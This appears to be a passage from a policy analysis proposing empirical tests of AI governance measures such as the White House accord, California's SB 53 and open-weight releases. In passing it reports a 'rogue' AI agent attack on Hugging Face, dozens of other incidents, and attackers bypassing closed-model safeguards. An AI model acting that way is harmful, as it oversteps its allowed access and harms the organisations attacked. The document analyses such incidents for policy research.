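The White House accord is the closest thing to an experiment, because some frontier developers signed it and others did not. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. If the accord changes behaviour, the signatories should improve more than Microsoft and Amazon after the December and January deadlines.

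The test has to compare improvements because the signatories may already have been ahead. Suppose the share of the accord's controls in place rises from 60% to 90% among signatories and from 40% to 60% among the others. The final gap is 30 percentage points, but 20 existed before the accord, so the accord accounts for at most 10. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It requires scoring both groups as they stood in September 2026, and it assumes that both would have improved by the same amount without the accord.

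That assumption is doubtful here. According to Stan, Mark Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, and a chief executive is unlikely to draft a commitment his own company would find hard to keep. Signatories also faced other pressures. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes regulators stepping up their investigations just as companies were starting to adopt the accord. If OpenAI hires an auditor in December, it may be responding to California's attorney general rather than to the accord.

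The comparison could also miss a real effect. If Microsoft's customers read the accord and demand the same controls, both groups will improve equally. A researcher would then find that signing made no difference, even though a market-driven standard had worked.

Hiring an auditor is a weak measure because it costs a large developer very little. A better measure would be whether a company delayed a release or withdrew a model because of what the auditor found.

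### The problem of small numbers

Two non-signatories are too few for a statistical comparison with the six signatories. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists AMD and Palantir among the other companies at the meeting, but AMD makes chips and Palantir mainly builds software around other companies' models. Chinese or European developers could be added, but they face different laws. Suppose a researcher nevertheless finds six suitable non-signatories.

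Fisher's exact test is designed for small groups like these. It calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise if signing had nothing to do with compliance. Suppose all six signatories comply but only one of the six non-signatories does. There are 792 ways to pick the seven compliant companies from the twelve, and six of those ways include all the signatories, so the chance is 6/792, or 0.76%. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles it to about 1.5% (p = 0.015). By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

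| Signatories complying | Non-signatories complying | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.002 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.015 |
| 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.015 |
| 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.061 |
| 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.061 |
| 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.080 |

The number of companies that comply must differ by at least five between signatories and non-signatories for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even five complying signatories and one complying non-signatory would not be enough.

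The test could therefore easily miss a real effect. If signing raised a company's chance of complying from 40% to 90%, the test would reach significance only about 14% of the time, so a non-significant result would be very poor evidence that the accord had failed. A significant result would not prove that the accord had worked, because the test does not account for why some companies signed.

Asking more questions about each company adds less information than it seems to, because a company that is careful about one thing tends to be careful about others. Wang and colleagues used 30 yes-or-no questions for the 2023 White House commitments. With that many questions, six companies provide 180 answers. If the correlation between answers from the same company is 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, those 180 answers carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

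Because so few companies develop frontier AI, dated documents may be more useful than statistics. If a board minute recorded that an auditor found a fault on 3 February and that the company postponed a release the next day, that single case would be strong evidence.

### Above and below a legal threshold

California wrote SB 53 partly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that officials can check. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed the more demanding SB 1047.

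Researchers could measure the law's effect by comparing developers just above and just below its $500 million revenue threshold. A developer with $510 million in revenue probably resembles one with $490 million, except that the larger one has to publish a safety framework. If developers just above the threshold disclose markedly more than those just below it, and this gap did not exist before 2026, the law is the most likely cause.

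Incident reports can help check this reasoning. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that any frontier developer must report critical incidents, whatever its revenue. The law therefore gives companies no reason to report more incidents once their revenue passes $500 million. If they do report more, large companies must differ from small ones in some other way, such as having more lawyers, and that difference could also explain a jump in disclosure.

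Unfortunately, there may be almost no companies near the $500 million threshold. Training a frontier model costs so much that most developers that can afford it are far above that figure, and Epoch AI had found only three models above the law's computing threshold by May 2026. Smaller developers also have to publish a brief report on how they handle catastrophic risks, so the two groups' obligations differ less than the threshold suggests.

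A small effect would be weak evidence about binding law in general, because a law that mostly mirrors existing industry practice, as California's does, should change little. The Illinois bill would make a better test because it requires outside audits. CSIS calls the states test beds for AI policy, but the same few developers operate in all of them. An audit that a company commissions for Illinois also covers models it sells in California, so comparing the two states would show no difference even if the Illinois law had caused every audit. The accord also asks for an outside auditor, which makes it harder to tell whether the accord or the law prompted a company to hire one.

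Incidents are harder to count than documents. Nobody had to report them to California before 2026, so there is no official earlier figure. A rise in reports may also reflect better detection or more honest companies. The law can also miss serious cases. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A low count in the state's first report would therefore not show that 2026 was a safe year.

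The definitions may also change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security. If legislators agree, companies will probably report more incidents even if their models behave no worse. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* adds that a state department must start annual reviews of which models and developers the law covers. Researchers would have to recount incidents from earlier years under any new definition.

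### Investment after an open release

Researchers could test Dean Ball's claim that open models deter investment by comparing closed developers' training budgets after an open release with forecasts made just before it. The forecasts would approximate what the developers would have spent without the release, so if the actual budgets fall short, the release may be the reason.

Shortages of chips or electricity could also cause a shortfall, but they would reduce spending on servers that run existing models too. Suppose analysts had expected closed developers to spend $100 billion on training in 2027 and cloud companies to spend $200 billion on servers for running models. The actual budgets are $85 billion and $190 billion, 15% and 5% below the forecasts. Shortages plausibly explain the shared 5%, which leaves 10 percentage points to attribute to the open release.

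Even that may be too much, because a cheap open model can increase demand for servers to run it. The 5% would then understate the effect of the shortages. Safety pauses also reduce training, and OpenAI announced one about three weeks after Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights.

A more basic difficulty is that investors may have expected a release like K3. If they had assumed since 2025 that open developers would keep catching up, they may have invested less all along, and K3's arrival would not change how much they invest. Researchers can measure only the effect of whatever surprised people about a release. They could combine data from several releases, ranking them by how far each exceeded forecasts, but few have exceeded forecasts by much.

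Venture capital figures are easier to find than training budgets but are a poor substitute. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that put California's AI-related venture capital at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. With about $183 billion linked to two companies, a single funding round that closes a month late could look like a collapse in investment. The article's figures are also hard to reconcile, because it reports that California received about 90% of American venture capital, which would be nine times the total for all other states, but elsewhere reports that it received three times that total.

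### Attacks after an open model catches up

People who favour open diffusion expect defenders to use open models to find and fix flaws, while those who want limits on release expect attackers to benefit first. The obvious time to compare these predictions is when an open-weight model matches what Mythos Preview could do in April 2026. In the joint British and American test of attacks on Chrome, Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models. Researchers should decide in advance which benchmark and score count as a match, so that nobody can later choose the date to fit the attack figures.

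Total cybercrime is too broad a measure because it includes fraud that needs no software flaw. A better study would compare attacks on the kinds of software the model can exploit with attacks on the kinds it is bad at exploiting. If only attacks on the first group increase, the model is a more likely cause than, say, a crime wave or a war.

A few weeks of data won't be enough. If attacks of the relevant kind average 20 a month and occur independently, a month's total will usually fall between about 11 and 29, so a rise to 26 would not stand out. Over six months, the expected total is 120 and the usual range is about 98 to 142, so 156 attacks, the same 30% increase, would be clear evidence of a change. Real attacks come in waves because one flaw can expose thousands of organisations at once, so the test would probably take longer than six months.

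Attackers may also use a closed model whose safeguards they have bypassed. Investigators can sometimes recover the attacker's software or logs, but often cannot tell which model was involved. If closed models were already enabling such attacks, the increase would begin before the open release, so researchers need monthly figures going back to at least April 2026.

If harm stays level after the release, patching times can help explain why. Faster patching, particularly among organisations that scan their own systems with open models, would support the dispersal argument. If patching times don't change, attackers may not have started using the model yet.

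### A costly measure that no law requires

In the hypothetical example from the case for binding law, company A loses $150 million if it tests its model and its rival does not. If a real company kept accepting a loss like that while a rival took its customers, and no law was expected, supporters of binding law would find it hard to explain.

Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos in April 2026, which no law required, is the best candidate so far for evidence that would tell the accounts apart. But Anthropic was already subject to laws in California and the EU, and it could expect lawsuits if a public release led to a wave of break-ins. Outsiders also don't know how much revenue it gave up, which may have been little if it had too few chips to serve everyone.

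Ordinary law makes a clean version of this test almost impossible in the United States, because a developer can fear a lawsuit over almost any dangerous practice, even in a state with no AI statute. Neither public nuisance law nor California's Unfair Competition Law was written for AI, but California relied on both when it sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

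A more realistic design would compare precautions by how likely the law is to require them. Researchers could list expensive precautions, note which ones appear in a law or a serious bill, and check every frontier developer against the whole list each year. If companies adopt only the precautions that legislators have proposed, fear of regulation is probably the main reason. If they also adopt others, such as giving competitors an expensive safety technique for free, the case for voluntary standards becomes much stronger. Researchers would need to check every developer because companies announce the precautions they take but rarely mention those they rejected.

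The dates of contracts and insurance renewals could show whether a developer adopted a precaution out of self-restraint or because of market pressure. If the developer adopted it a week after a bank refused to renew a contract with them, market pressure was probably the reason.

### The missing data

The most important missing evidence is a set of comparable incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must deliver its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the office to anonymise and aggregate the information and exempts the underlying reports from public records requests, so the state's report will not let outsiders compare companies above and below the revenue threshold. CalMatters (2025)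 noted that companies may also redact what they publish themselves to protect trade secrets.

The office could probably publish more without naming anyone. For each incident, it could give the type and the number of days from start to discovery and from discovery to the first corrective step. Researchers need those intervals to measure response lag. Splitting the figures by company size would be riskier, because a category with only one or two developers would identify them.

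Even the state lacks some of this information. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI gave no detailed information on dozens of others. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Developers could settle part of this argument by publishing incident reports in a common format. Employees are another source of information, and the attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports by January 2027.

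Audit results will be missing too unless the accord's signatories choose to release them. For each audit, the company or its auditor could publish the overall verdict, the number of serious faults and the date by which the company fixed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did for each part of it and whether they changed anything because of it. For the accord, that would be late March 2027. Companies will be tempted to credit the accord with things they had already planned, so each report should include a dated description of the controls that existed before the company signed.

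Insurers know which precautions earn an AI developer a lower premium and which risks they refuse to cover, but they keep these terms confidential. A trade association could publish averages across insurers. State insurance regulators already receive many standard policy forms, although large companies often buy custom policies that insurers don't have to file. Insurers also hold claims data that would help with the test on cyberattacks, and software companies such as Google can see how quickly users install a patch. Customers rarely publish their contracts with AI developers, but governments could publish the safety clauses in theirs.

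The federal government could report how many models developers have submitted for voluntary testing, and how many they changed or delayed as a result. An early opportunity is the report from the administration's AI task force, which the president announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring say the report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

California's lawsuit may produce the best evidence about motives. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages from the summer of 2026, which might show whether OpenAI's managers were discussing their safety framework, their customers or Congress when they decided to pause. A settlement could keep those messages private.
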